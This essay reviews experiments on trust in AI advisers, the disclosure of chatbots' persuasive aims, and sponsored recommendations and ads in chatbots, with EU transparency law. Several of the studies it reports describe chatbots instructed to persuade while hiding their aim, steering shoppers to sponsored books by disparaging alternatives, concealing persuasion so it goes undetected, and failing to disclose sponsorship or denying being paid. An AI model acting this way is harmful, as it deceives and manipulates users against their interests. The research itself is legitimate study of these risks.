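Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States with a standard questionnaire. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers that the researchers had matched to their answers. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the advisers replied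 roughly as follows:

- The first shared her values and recommended the option they favoured. It told her to go, because being there shows that she cares.
- The second recommended the same option for reasons she cared about less. It told her to go, because that would show competence and help her reputation.
- The third shared her values but recommended the opposite. It told her to stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending herself.

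Participants wanted to ask the third adviser 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. Shared values alone don't explain this preference, because the first adviser shared the participant's values just as fully as the third but was chosen only about as often as the second. Participants may have liked hearing a case for the other option in terms they accepted. The study didn't include an adviser that disagreed with the participant on both the values and the decision, so we can't tell how much an AI gains by sharing someone's values.

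Participants then considered new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job applicants, without seeing what the advisers would do. They no longer preferred the third adviser, and did not reliably prefer either of the others. They refused all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and 38% when it would act for them. Twenty-eight of the 121 participants would not let any adviser act for them on any task. Those who most strongly favoured one value over another were also more likely to refuse to consult an adviser or let one draft a message, even though two of the three advisers argued from the value they favoured.

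This result seems inconsistent with the security robot study. If good intentions matter most when a machine has discretion, shared values should have mattered most when the adviser could act alone, but they made no visible difference there. The two studies may not conflict, because the robot's intent was described outright, whereas participants here had to infer each adviser's values from its earlier replies and guess how it would behave in a new situation. The many refusals also left fewer choices to compare, which makes a modest preference hard to detect. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that people will hand over a task because an AI shares their values.

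The study also shows how easily a system can appear to share a person's values. In every dilemma, the researchers could use the same value to argue for either option, and 42 people who checked a larger set of such replies could usually identify the intended value. An adviser that talks about caring for friends may therefore recommend either the party or the presentation. Its language shows that it can argue from that value, but not that the value determines its recommendation.

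### Why participants believed what they read

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the good intention as part of a description or video. Participants had no second source to check it against and probably took it as a premise of the experiment. The experiments therefore come close to measuring how much people would trust a system if they accepted that it meant well. Outside an experiment, many people won't accept it. Suppose a bookshop's promise to put readers first adds one point of trust among customers who believe it and nothing among the rest. If a third believe it, average trust rises by only a third of a point. In the CBS poll, 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, so the effect is plausibly much smaller outside experiments.

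Some people may be less suspicious of the AI than of its maker. In one study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered an AI either for making moral decisions or for checking that others keep to moral standards. The AI's lack of ulterior motives was mentioned by 35% of those who considered the checking role and 18% of those who considered the decision-making role. Those in the checking group who mentioned it saw the AI as free of the self-interest that tempts a human inspector to relax the rules. Even if the software has no self-interest, a company with interests of its own could have written the rules, so people who hold this belief may trust a system's stated aims too readily.

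Participants also risked nothing by believing the description. They watched the robot on a screen, so it could not fire at them, the overpriced phone contract was imaginary, and Prissé and colleagues paid everyone the same voucher whatever grades they gave. A person who would lose money by trusting the wrong company might look for evidence before accepting its word, or might refuse to deal with it. We don't know which, because none of these studies made participants risk their own money by believing a false statement.

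They also did not test whether people can tell a true statement of intent from a false one. A rise in trust improves calibration only if the stated intention is true. Unverified statements carry little information, because a company with bad intentions can publish the same sentence. *AI and My Values* (2026), an interview study of an AI's attempts to infer and explain people's values, acknowledges a similar limit. It warns that an explanation's rhetoric may sway users, and it treats participants' judgements as evidence of how well the AI's account of their values came across, not of whether it was accurate.

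Researchers could test this with a repeated decision task. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), 24 students searched a series of sites with advice from an intelligent agent, on missions that required them to trade off saving health and saving time. After each site, they rated their trust in the agent, and the researchers recorded whether they had followed its recommendation. An experimenter could add a statement of the agent's aim to such a task, make it false for half the participants, and pay participants according to the outcome. The results would show whether the statement changes how often people follow the agent's advice as well as how much they say they trust it, and how long a false statement keeps influencing them once they can see its consequences.

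## What happens when a chatbot discloses that it is trying to persuade?

People change their minds about half as much when they learn beforehand that a chatbot has instructions to persuade them. Learning only that it is an AI makes almost no difference. Both results come from an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). The chatbot had an aim that its users might want to resist, unlike the benevolent security robot. The experiment measured how far participants' opinions moved and what they thought of the chatbot and the campaign behind it.

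### Persuasion knowledge

Marketing researchers explain such results through persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them, and how. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, credit the 1994 article with inspiring a large body of work in consumer psychology, advertising and other fields.

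Suppose the bookshop's chatbot tells a customer that a novel is "selling fast". At first she may take this as a fact about demand. Then she remembers that shops like to hurry their customers, and infers that this one wants her to buy now. She now sees the remark as a sign of what the shop wants, and as weaker evidence that the novel is good. She can judge whether the tactic is effective and fair, then respond in whatever way suits her purposes. She might look for reasons to doubt the claim, or buy the book anyway because she wanted it. This also affects what she thinks of the shop.

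People don't always infer that someone is trying to persuade them. According to the summary in *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that whether they do depends on how readily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A customer who is busy reading and typing replies may have little spare capacity. A disclosure reveals the motive, so it should matter most when people would not have inferred it themselves. It should also separately affect how far people accept the message and what they think of the sender.

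### An experiment with 60 policies

Each participant in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment rated one of 60 policies on three scales from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated the policy again. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its system prompt, which had worked best in an earlier UK experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructed it to persuade with new facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal.

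The chatbot was identical for everyone and received no information about what participants had read. Only the disclosure differed:

- **No disclosure** (509 people). Participants saw a plain chat window.
- **AI label** (494 people). A card showed the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and explained that the conversation partner was a chatbot and not a person. Participants had to keep it open for at least ten seconds. A banner with a similar message stayed above and below the chat.
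- **Intent disclosure** (497 people). The card also warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and revealed its instruction to hide this aim. It quoted part of the system prompt word for word and listed the kinds of evidence the chatbot would use. The banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion.

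Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure.

The half-point difference between the label and no disclosure could easily be chance. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one, so the researchers ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to count an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. After adjusting for participants' starting opinions and the policies they discussed, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within 3.7 points of zero, so the test rules out a larger effect (p = 0.002).

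Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced the shift in opinion by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). This removed half of the chatbot's influence, but Cohen's d was only 0.25 because opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Even the chatbot's full influence was modest compared with the ordinary differences between people. The estimated effect of disclosure had the same direction for all 60 policies, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems because the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average.

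The table shows how participants judged the chatbot and the campaign. Except in the first row, the averages are the researchers' statistical model estimates for someone who started out neutral about the policy.

| Outcome | No disclosure | AI label | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in support (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
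| Perceived manipulation (1 to 7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Counterarguing (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0 to 100) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1 to 7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Support for penalising the campaign (1 to 7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

Participants who read the intent disclosure were more aware of the persuasion attempt and argued against it more, as Friestad and Wright's model predicts. In their messages, 15.5% of them used a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I doubt", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure and 7.5% of those who saw the label. The intent group also felt cooler towards the chatbot and found it more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier than the label group. Although they had read that the chatbot would try to change their minds and hide that it was doing so, they still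 tended to disagree that it had tried to manipulate them, with an average rating below the scale's midpoint of 4.

Participants who read the intent disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and gave more support to penalties. The researchers measured support for penalties with statements such as "An organization using this approach is untrustworthy". Both differences were about a third of a point, and the average participant still found the methods more acceptable than not. The AI label alone had no such effect.

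Only 79% of the intent group could recall the disclosure afterwards, whereas 98% of the label group recalled the label. If the disclosure had no effect on people who missed it, it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among those who noticed it.

### Why the AI label made no difference

Nearly all participants knew they were talking with an AI chatbot, even without a label. When asked who they had talked with, 98% of those who saw no disclosure said it was an AI chatbot, as did 99% in each of the other groups. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

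This explanation fits a live chatbot, but it can't be complete, because AI labels also fail to reduce persuasion when they tell people something new. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a written argument for one of four policies. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all of the arguments, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some nothing about the author. Only 31% of those told nothing thought an AI had written the message. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

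People don't seem to discount an argument because an AI wrote it, at least when the argument consists of evidence. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical messages are credible whoever writes them, but that an AI label might weaken more personal messages. Their label also called the AI an expert, which could have offset some distrust. In one subgroup, older people, the AI label reduced persuasion by about 3 points compared with the human label.

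Conversations about conspiracy theories gave a similar result. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief with a chatbot that argued against it. The researchers introduced it to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions. This fits the conclusion of *Just the Facts* (2026) that such conversations work mainly by supplying relevant counterevidence.

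There are exceptions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes several experiments in which people rated arguments or messages less favourably if they carried an AI label. In one, people thought the source less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

In a recent experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, a chatbot was also less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against a theory that participants believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person. Participants also saw the supposed person as more neutral, and the researchers' analysis linked this to the larger drop. The researchers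 had expected people to find a machine more impartial. To explain the result, they suggest that health matters more to people personally and that views of chatbots may have soured since the earlier studies.

Two features of the study weaken this result. Participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so changing their minds may have led some to judge their partner more kindly. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. This may have left a more trusting group to compare with the AI group, although the two groups were similar in age, education and initial belief.

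The clearest evidence that perceived motives matter comes from a study in which all participants knew they were using ChatGPT. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as believing that "Buy American" policies make the country richer. Before ChatGPT tried to correct the misconception, some participants read that its training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Some of them also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warning with the photograph reduced the chatbot's corrective effect by 28%. As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who received this warning argued more instead of withdrawing from the conversation.

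Information about a source therefore seems to reduce its influence mainly when it changes people's beliefs about the source's goals. People learn a lot about those goals when they are told that an AI favours their opponents or has instructions to change their opinion, but little when they are told only that it is an AI.

### What the experiment leaves open

The intent disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The secrecy may have mattered a good deal, because people who don't mind a campaign seeking their support may become much more careful when they read that its chatbot was told not to admit it. Participants in all three groups had heard that the conversation was campaign outreach, and even those who saw no disclosure scored above the midpoint on average for persuasion knowledge. The intent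 disclosure must have added something to this general suspicion, but that may have been certainty about the aim rather than shock at the secrecy. Participants' agreement that they felt deceived rose only from 1.74 to 2.02 on a seven-point scale.

Some of the reduction could also come from how participants reported their opinions. People who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their minds may not want to admit that it succeeded, or may guess that the researchers expect them to resist. Either would make the disclosure look more protective than it is. A follow-up study that measured a choice, such as whether to donate to the campaign, would help separate real resistance from a wish to appear resistant.

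The researchers tested only one model, using one evidence-based style of persuasion. They also chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before, so that there would be some persuasion for a disclosure to reduce. The effect was similar for the less persuadable half of the policies (6.2 points) and the more persuadable half (7.6 points), but none of the 60 policies was one on which chatbots usually fail to persuade. People who see such a notice every day may also stop reading it.

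Participants could not leave before completing two rounds, and only five people quit while a disclosure card was on their screen. But these were survey participants, whereas a voter whom a campaign contacts at home can close the window. If the intent disclosure made half of such voters leave at once and halved the effect on the rest, the campaign would lose about three-quarters of its influence. However, participants in the intent group wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure, so some people may enjoy arguing with a chatbot whose aim they know.

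### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the Act's transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their AI label on the identity disclosure that Article 50(1) requires.

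The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how providers can comply. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. People must receive clear notice by the start of their first interaction. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". In riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions, providers will probably need to repeat the notice. The Commission also warns against repeating notices so often that people stop seeing them, an effect it calls "banner blindness".

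The Act makes an exception when it is obvious that the system is an AI, and another for some uses in law enforcement. The Commission reads the first exception narrowly, so it applies only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A chatbot that 98% of users recognise as an AI without a label may still not qualify. The people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's sample take surveys online and are probably better at recognising AI than most. A chatbot open to the general public will also reach children and others who find this harder.

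The Commission says the notice is meant to help people calibrate their trust. The experiments suggest it will do little for people who already know they are talking to an AI. It can still protect the few who don't, such as a lonely person who believes a companion chatbot is human.

Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should also disclose on whose behalf they act. A tenant negotiating with a landlord's AI agent would then know whose side it is on and could guess much about its aim. But she would not learn its instructions, such as the lowest rent it may accept or whether it should hurry her. The Act also leaves other disclosure duties in place, including the consumer law that forbids businesses to mislead customers about a product's main characteristics. That law would not normally cover a campaign for a tax policy.

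The EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, require more disclosure. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe them, anyone who publishes a political advertisement must identify it as one and name its sponsor. If the sponsor uses personal data to target people, those people must also be told the main criteria and logic used to select them. The regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think its approach would suit chatbots better than the AI Act's.

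The experiment doesn't directly support copying those sponsor-disclosure rules. Participants in every group had already heard that a campaign was behind the chatbot, yet opinions still moved by about 13 points in the groups that learned nothing more. A much more specific statement of the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the effect. The campaign was unnamed, however, and a familiar name might have made people warier.

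### Should campaigns have to disclose a chatbot's aim?

The strongest reason to require disclosure by law is that a chatbot's aim won't come out otherwise. Users can't see the system prompt, which in this experiment included an instruction to hide the chatbot's aim. A campaign has little reason to disclose the aim voluntarily, since doing so would halve its chatbot's influence and damage its own reputation while its rivals stayed silent. A legal duty would impose the same losses on all campaigns. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also argue that covert influence is morally objectionable because it conceals a purpose, which an AI label doesn't reveal.

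The same duty would weaken campaigns that most people want to succeed. For example, a health ministry's chatbot might use only sound evidence to encourage parents to vaccinate their children against measles. If it had to announce that it was trying to change parents' minds, it might persuade fewer of them, and some might think worse of the ministry. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this trade-off. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that a warning can make a chatbot less persuasive even when it is correcting mistakes and has instructions to stay truthful. Among people who strongly held a misconception, 34% of those who had read no warning abandoned it, compared with 22% of those who had read the stronger warning.

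Their warning was also unreliable, since Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned towards Republican sources and Republicans read the reverse. It still weakened the correction's effect on both parties. A claim about a chatbot's motives can evidently reduce the chatbot's influence whether or not the claim is true.

An accurate disclosure of intent may still lead people to discount good evidence. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the 12,681 factual claims in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment as accurate, so the disclosure mostly weakened the influence of true statements. True statements can still mislead if a campaign picks only those that favour its side, and people who learn of this selection have good reason to change their views less. How much less depends on what the campaign left out. The researchers did not measure that, so we can't tell whether a shift of 6.3 points was closer to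 what the evidence justified than a shift of 13.1. To find out whether the disclosure improves calibration, they would need to test it with both balanced and misleading arguments and see whether people resist the misleading ones more.

The ministry could reduce the damage by having its chatbot state its aim from the start, so that there would be no secrecy to reveal later. The experiment did not test a chatbot that was open about its aim, so it is unknown whether people would penalise one less.

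A disclosure depends on the honesty of the campaign that writes it. If two campaigns use the same system prompt, but one publishes it and the other writes that its chatbot "shares information about the policy", the public would discount the honest campaign more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Even an accurate copy of a chatbot's instructions does not fully show what it will do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot refused in five of ten trials before the experiment to argue for a flat tax that might cost poorer people more, until they reworded the policy. In five of the 1,500 conversations that followed, it offered a neutral comparison instead of trying to persuade. Two of those five people had seen no disclosure of its intent, and the other three had just read that it would try to change their minds.

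## What happens when the goal is to sell something?

In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants picked a book they expected to receive instead of only rating their opinions. When a chatbot had instructions to promote certain books, 61% of shoppers chose one of them, about three times the rate expected by chance. The share was still 56% when the researchers labelled those books "Sponsored" and warned people beforehand. Disclosure seems to have reduced the chatbot's influence much less here than in the political experiment, where revealing the chatbot's aim halved its influence.

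### The bookshop experiment

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and gave them a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Those who shopped by chat talked to one of five models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each time the model searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched the request, one of them marked at random as sponsored. A person who chose blindly would therefore pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. There were five versions of the shop:

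- **Search with placement.** An ordinary search page put the sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat with placement.** The chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion.** The chatbot had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books.
- **Persuasion with disclosure.** The instructions were the same, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one.
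- **Concealed persuasion.** The chatbot had instructions to persuade people without their noticing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
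| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving the sponsored books from a search page into a chat made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could be chance. The instruction to persuade added another 34 points, so the chat format alone doesn't explain the chatbot's influence. The researchers found no reliable differences between the five models.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, propose a general measure of such influence:

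P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation and π the company's promotion of the product. The first term is the probability that the user ends up with the product when the company promotes it, and the second is the same probability when the company does nothing. In the bookshop, sponsored books were chosen at random, which fixes the second term at 20%, so persuasion had an influence of about 41 percentage points. An ordinary customer can't do this calculation, because she has only one conversation and doesn't know what the chatbot would have said without a sponsor.

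Few participants noticed that the chatbot was steering them. After shopping, they said whether they had seen any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. In the persuasion version, only 22% reported any bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive. The models held back some of their methods to avoid notice, and the share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 percentage points. The share was still twice what would be expected by chance, and fewer than one in six participants reported any bias. A shop more worried about getting caught than about sales might prefer this version.

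Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created real interest, since people pushed into a book they didn't want should have taken the money. But every sponsored book was among the five best matches for the participant's request, so participants who followed the chatbot's advice may have lost little. The experiment doesn't show whether people would be as content with an unsuitable or overpriced product. Participants also weren't spending their own money.

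The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Salvi and colleagues see this as a reaction against manipulation. Part of the difference from the search version may simply be that more people in the persuasion versions had chosen a sponsored book and so had something to reconsider. That can't explain the 3.2-point fall in the chat with placement, where only slightly more people had chosen a sponsored book than in the search version. People may mind a sponsored recommendation more when it comes from an AI they have been talking to.

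### What a label on a product leaves out

The disclosure may have had some effect. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1 point. Even a 12.5-point fall would have removed only about 30% of the chatbot's influence above chance. The two groups were also in separate studies about three weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little weaker than one within a single experiment.

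Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned from the label that the product was sponsored but didn't see the chatbot's argument as persuasion. Suppose the reader looking for a holiday novel gets five suggestions. The chatbot says that the sponsored thriller is perfect for someone who loved last year's favourite, and that an unsponsored novel "takes a while to get going". Only the thriller has a label, so the remark about the other book looks like honest criticism even though it is part of the same sales effort.

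Analysis of the conversations suggests that such remarks matter. In the persuasion version, the models were 55 percentage points more likely to give caveats or warnings about unsponsored books than about sponsored ones. They also wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book. The tactic most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book was giving caveats about the alternatives (21 points), followed by describing the alternatives flatly (19 points) and tying the sponsored book to the customer's tastes (12 points). Praise wasn't clearly associated with choice, probably because nearly every sponsored book received it. These figures don't prove that the tactics changed people's minds, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation, and some customers may have prompted more caveats and also been easier to sell to.

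The debriefing offers some support for this account. People who had seen labels throughout gave up their books about as often as people who had seen none, which suggests they learned something from the debriefing that the labels had not conveyed. But the debriefing also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which could have annoyed people whatever they already knew.

Alternatively, participants may have understood the labels and not minded. A publisher's payment doesn't make a novel worse, and the book was free. The detection score reached only 35% in the labelled version, but that doesn't rule this out, because the researchers asked about bias, and someone who has seen an open promotion may not call it biased.

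The contrast with the political experiment probably has several causes. The bookshop's warning was more general than the card in that experiment, which quoted the chatbot's instructions. People also already have opinions about taxes, which they can fall back on if they distrust the chatbot. A shopper who has never heard of any of the five novels has no reason to prefer one of the other four, so she may take the recommended book even if she stops believing the chatbot. An experiment that showed shoppers the more specific card would help separate these explanations.

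### Trust in a chatbot that carries ads

Salvi and colleagues measured people's choices but not their trust in the chatbot. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked about trust and credibility directly in *GenAI Advertising*. They had 179 Americans use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some got ordinary answers, some got answers with product placements written into the text, and some got the same kind of placements with a small "Sponsored" link below each answer. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30 people. They presented the study as research on the chatbot's personality and did not mention advertising until participants had rated the chatbot.

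People rated the GPT-4o chatbot as more credible and helpful when its answers contained unlabelled ads than when they contained none. Labelling the ads lowered both ratings, but they stayed higher than without ads. Tang and colleagues summarise their results by saying that disclosure made the chatbot less trustworthy. For GPT-4o, that is true only in comparison with unlabelled ads.

Some participants mistook the product links for references. One wrote that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the ads made the chatbot look more able, when they should have raised doubts about its benevolence. The answers had not improved. In an automated test in which another model graded conversations, a smaller version of GPT-4o scored lower in every category when it carried ads. Trust was poorly calibrated because it rose even though the chatbot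 had not become more trustworthy.

About half the people who were shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only four clicked on it. About 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no. Such an answer can undo the disclosure printed beneath it. Tang and colleagues suggest letting users ask the chatbot why they are seeing an ad and control the ads through the conversation.

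Opinions were much harsher after the researchers raised the subject of advertising. Participants called ads in chatbots intrusive, biased and manipulative, and 22 said the ads had damaged their trust. This agrees with the phone-plan study by McGrath and colleagues. Hidden sponsorship lowers trust when people learn about it, but many users of a real chatbot won't find out.

Groups of about 30 are too small to measure these differences well. A comparison between two such groups can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.7 or more, which is larger than most effects of disclosure. The study gives a plausible direction for the effect of a label on trust, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

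*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested, without human participants, whether a chatbot will itself tell customers about its sponsors. It repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model works for a travel site that has sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. A simulated customer can fly with a sponsor for $1,200 to $1,500, or with another airline on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsor 47% of the time on average. Two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

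In another version, the customer asked to book the cheaper airline by name. The open-weight models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of cases, and in 72% of those they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. The exact rates may not apply to current products, because another model judged the answers and none of the twelve models is among today's most capable. But the results show that a company can't rely on a model to disclose sponsors unless it has trained or instructed the model to do so.

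Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to ask the chatbot for a neutral comparison table first. When customers did this, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. This works even if the customer doesn't know about the sponsors, because the table puts the prices side by side. It should help less with novels, because a table can't show how good a story is and the customer would still be relying on the chatbot's description.

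### Human advisers with a conflict of interest

Doctors, brokers and other advisers often earn more from some recommendations than from others. Psychologists have found that disclosing such a conflict of interest can leave the person advised worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only from a distance. Advisers who had looked at the jar more closely suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was accurate, others when it was high.

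When estimators learned that their adviser profited from high estimates, they discounted the advice, but not by enough. Advisers also inflated their suggestions more when they knew that the estimators had been told. The estimators did worse with disclosure than without it, and the advisers did better. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel they have moral licence to be biased because the other person has been warned.

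Disclosure can also create pressure to comply. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet followed the advice more often. Refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt, and some felt they should help the adviser get paid. The pressure weakened when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A patient whose surgeon admits to earning more from operations may therefore find it harder to refuse one, even though she has more reason to.

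The chatbot experiments test some of these findings. In the bookshop experiment, most participants still chose a sponsored book after a warning, which fits the finding that people discount biased advice too little. But Cain and colleagues could measure how large the discount should have been because the jar of coins had a known value, whereas nobody can say exactly how much less a reader should believe a chatbot's praise of a novel.

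Salvi and colleagues also compared the models' tactics with and without the labels, which bears on the idea of a moral licence. The tactics were almost the same, so the models did not exaggerate more to make up for the disclosure, though they sometimes presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality. In a real shop, however, the managers who write the chatbot's instructions are the ones who might feel licensed. The researchers kept those instructions constant, so the experiment can't show whether managers who add a "Sponsored" label then feel free to tell the chatbot to sell harder.

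The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell slightly after the disclosure, whereas pressure to comply would have raised it. People may worry less about insulting software than about insulting a doctor. The test is indirect, though, because the warning came from the study and its labels. A chatbot that disclosed its own conflict of interest in a friendly conversation might create more pressure, but neither Salvi and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested that.

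### Advertising in chatbots in 2026

OpenAI's Sam Altman had called ads a "last resort". He also once described the combination of ads and AI as "unsettling", according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. Storyboard18 reports that Altman cited the cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who prefer not to pay. Maier and colleagues put the pilot's reported revenue at about $100 million a year after six weeks.

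OpenAI promised that ads would always be separate from ChatGPT's answers, be clearly labelled, and not influence the answers. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, the company matches the topic of a conversation to ads that advertisers have submitted. If the user allows personalised ads, it may also use past chats. OpenAI says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model.

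*Advertising in AI Chatbots*, published by the advertising industry body NAI, shows what ChatGPT displayed in May 2026 when a user asked for the best self-driving cars. Below the answer was a Volkswagen ad marked as sponsored, with the line "Ads do not influence answers you get from ChatGPT." According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, users can avoid ads by paying for a Plus or Pro plan, or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free plan.

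*Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) distinguishes static ads, which are independent of the answer, from generative ads, where the system uses sponsored material to write the answer itself. ChatGPT's ads are static, according to OpenAI's description. They resemble the placement versions of the bookshop more than the persuasion versions, although the bookshop put sponsored books among the recommendations and OpenAI puts its ads below the answer. The most worrying results in both experiments come from ads inside the conversation, so they show what could happen if a company stopped keeping ads separate from answers, not that the ads now in ChatGPT manipulate people.

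Qiu and Mei found no major company that publicly described selling space inside an answer's text, as of May 2026. They compared what the companies say about their own services:

| Service | Stated position on ads |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers on the Free and Go plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation |
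| Google AI Overviews | Ads above and below the overview and, in some countries, within it |
| Meta AI | Conversations may help personalise ads on Meta's other services; no paid placement in chats disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product listings, but advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, no unsolicited product placements |

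Anthropic makes the broadest promise, that Claude will have no ads at all, while OpenAI promises to keep ads apart from answers. Users can tell more easily whether a chatbot has ads than whether ads influence its answers. Neither promise is permanent, and companies have changed their positions in both directions. OpenAI adopted ads after its chief executive had spoken against them, and Perplexity experimented with ads in 2024 but now says that its product listings are not for sale.

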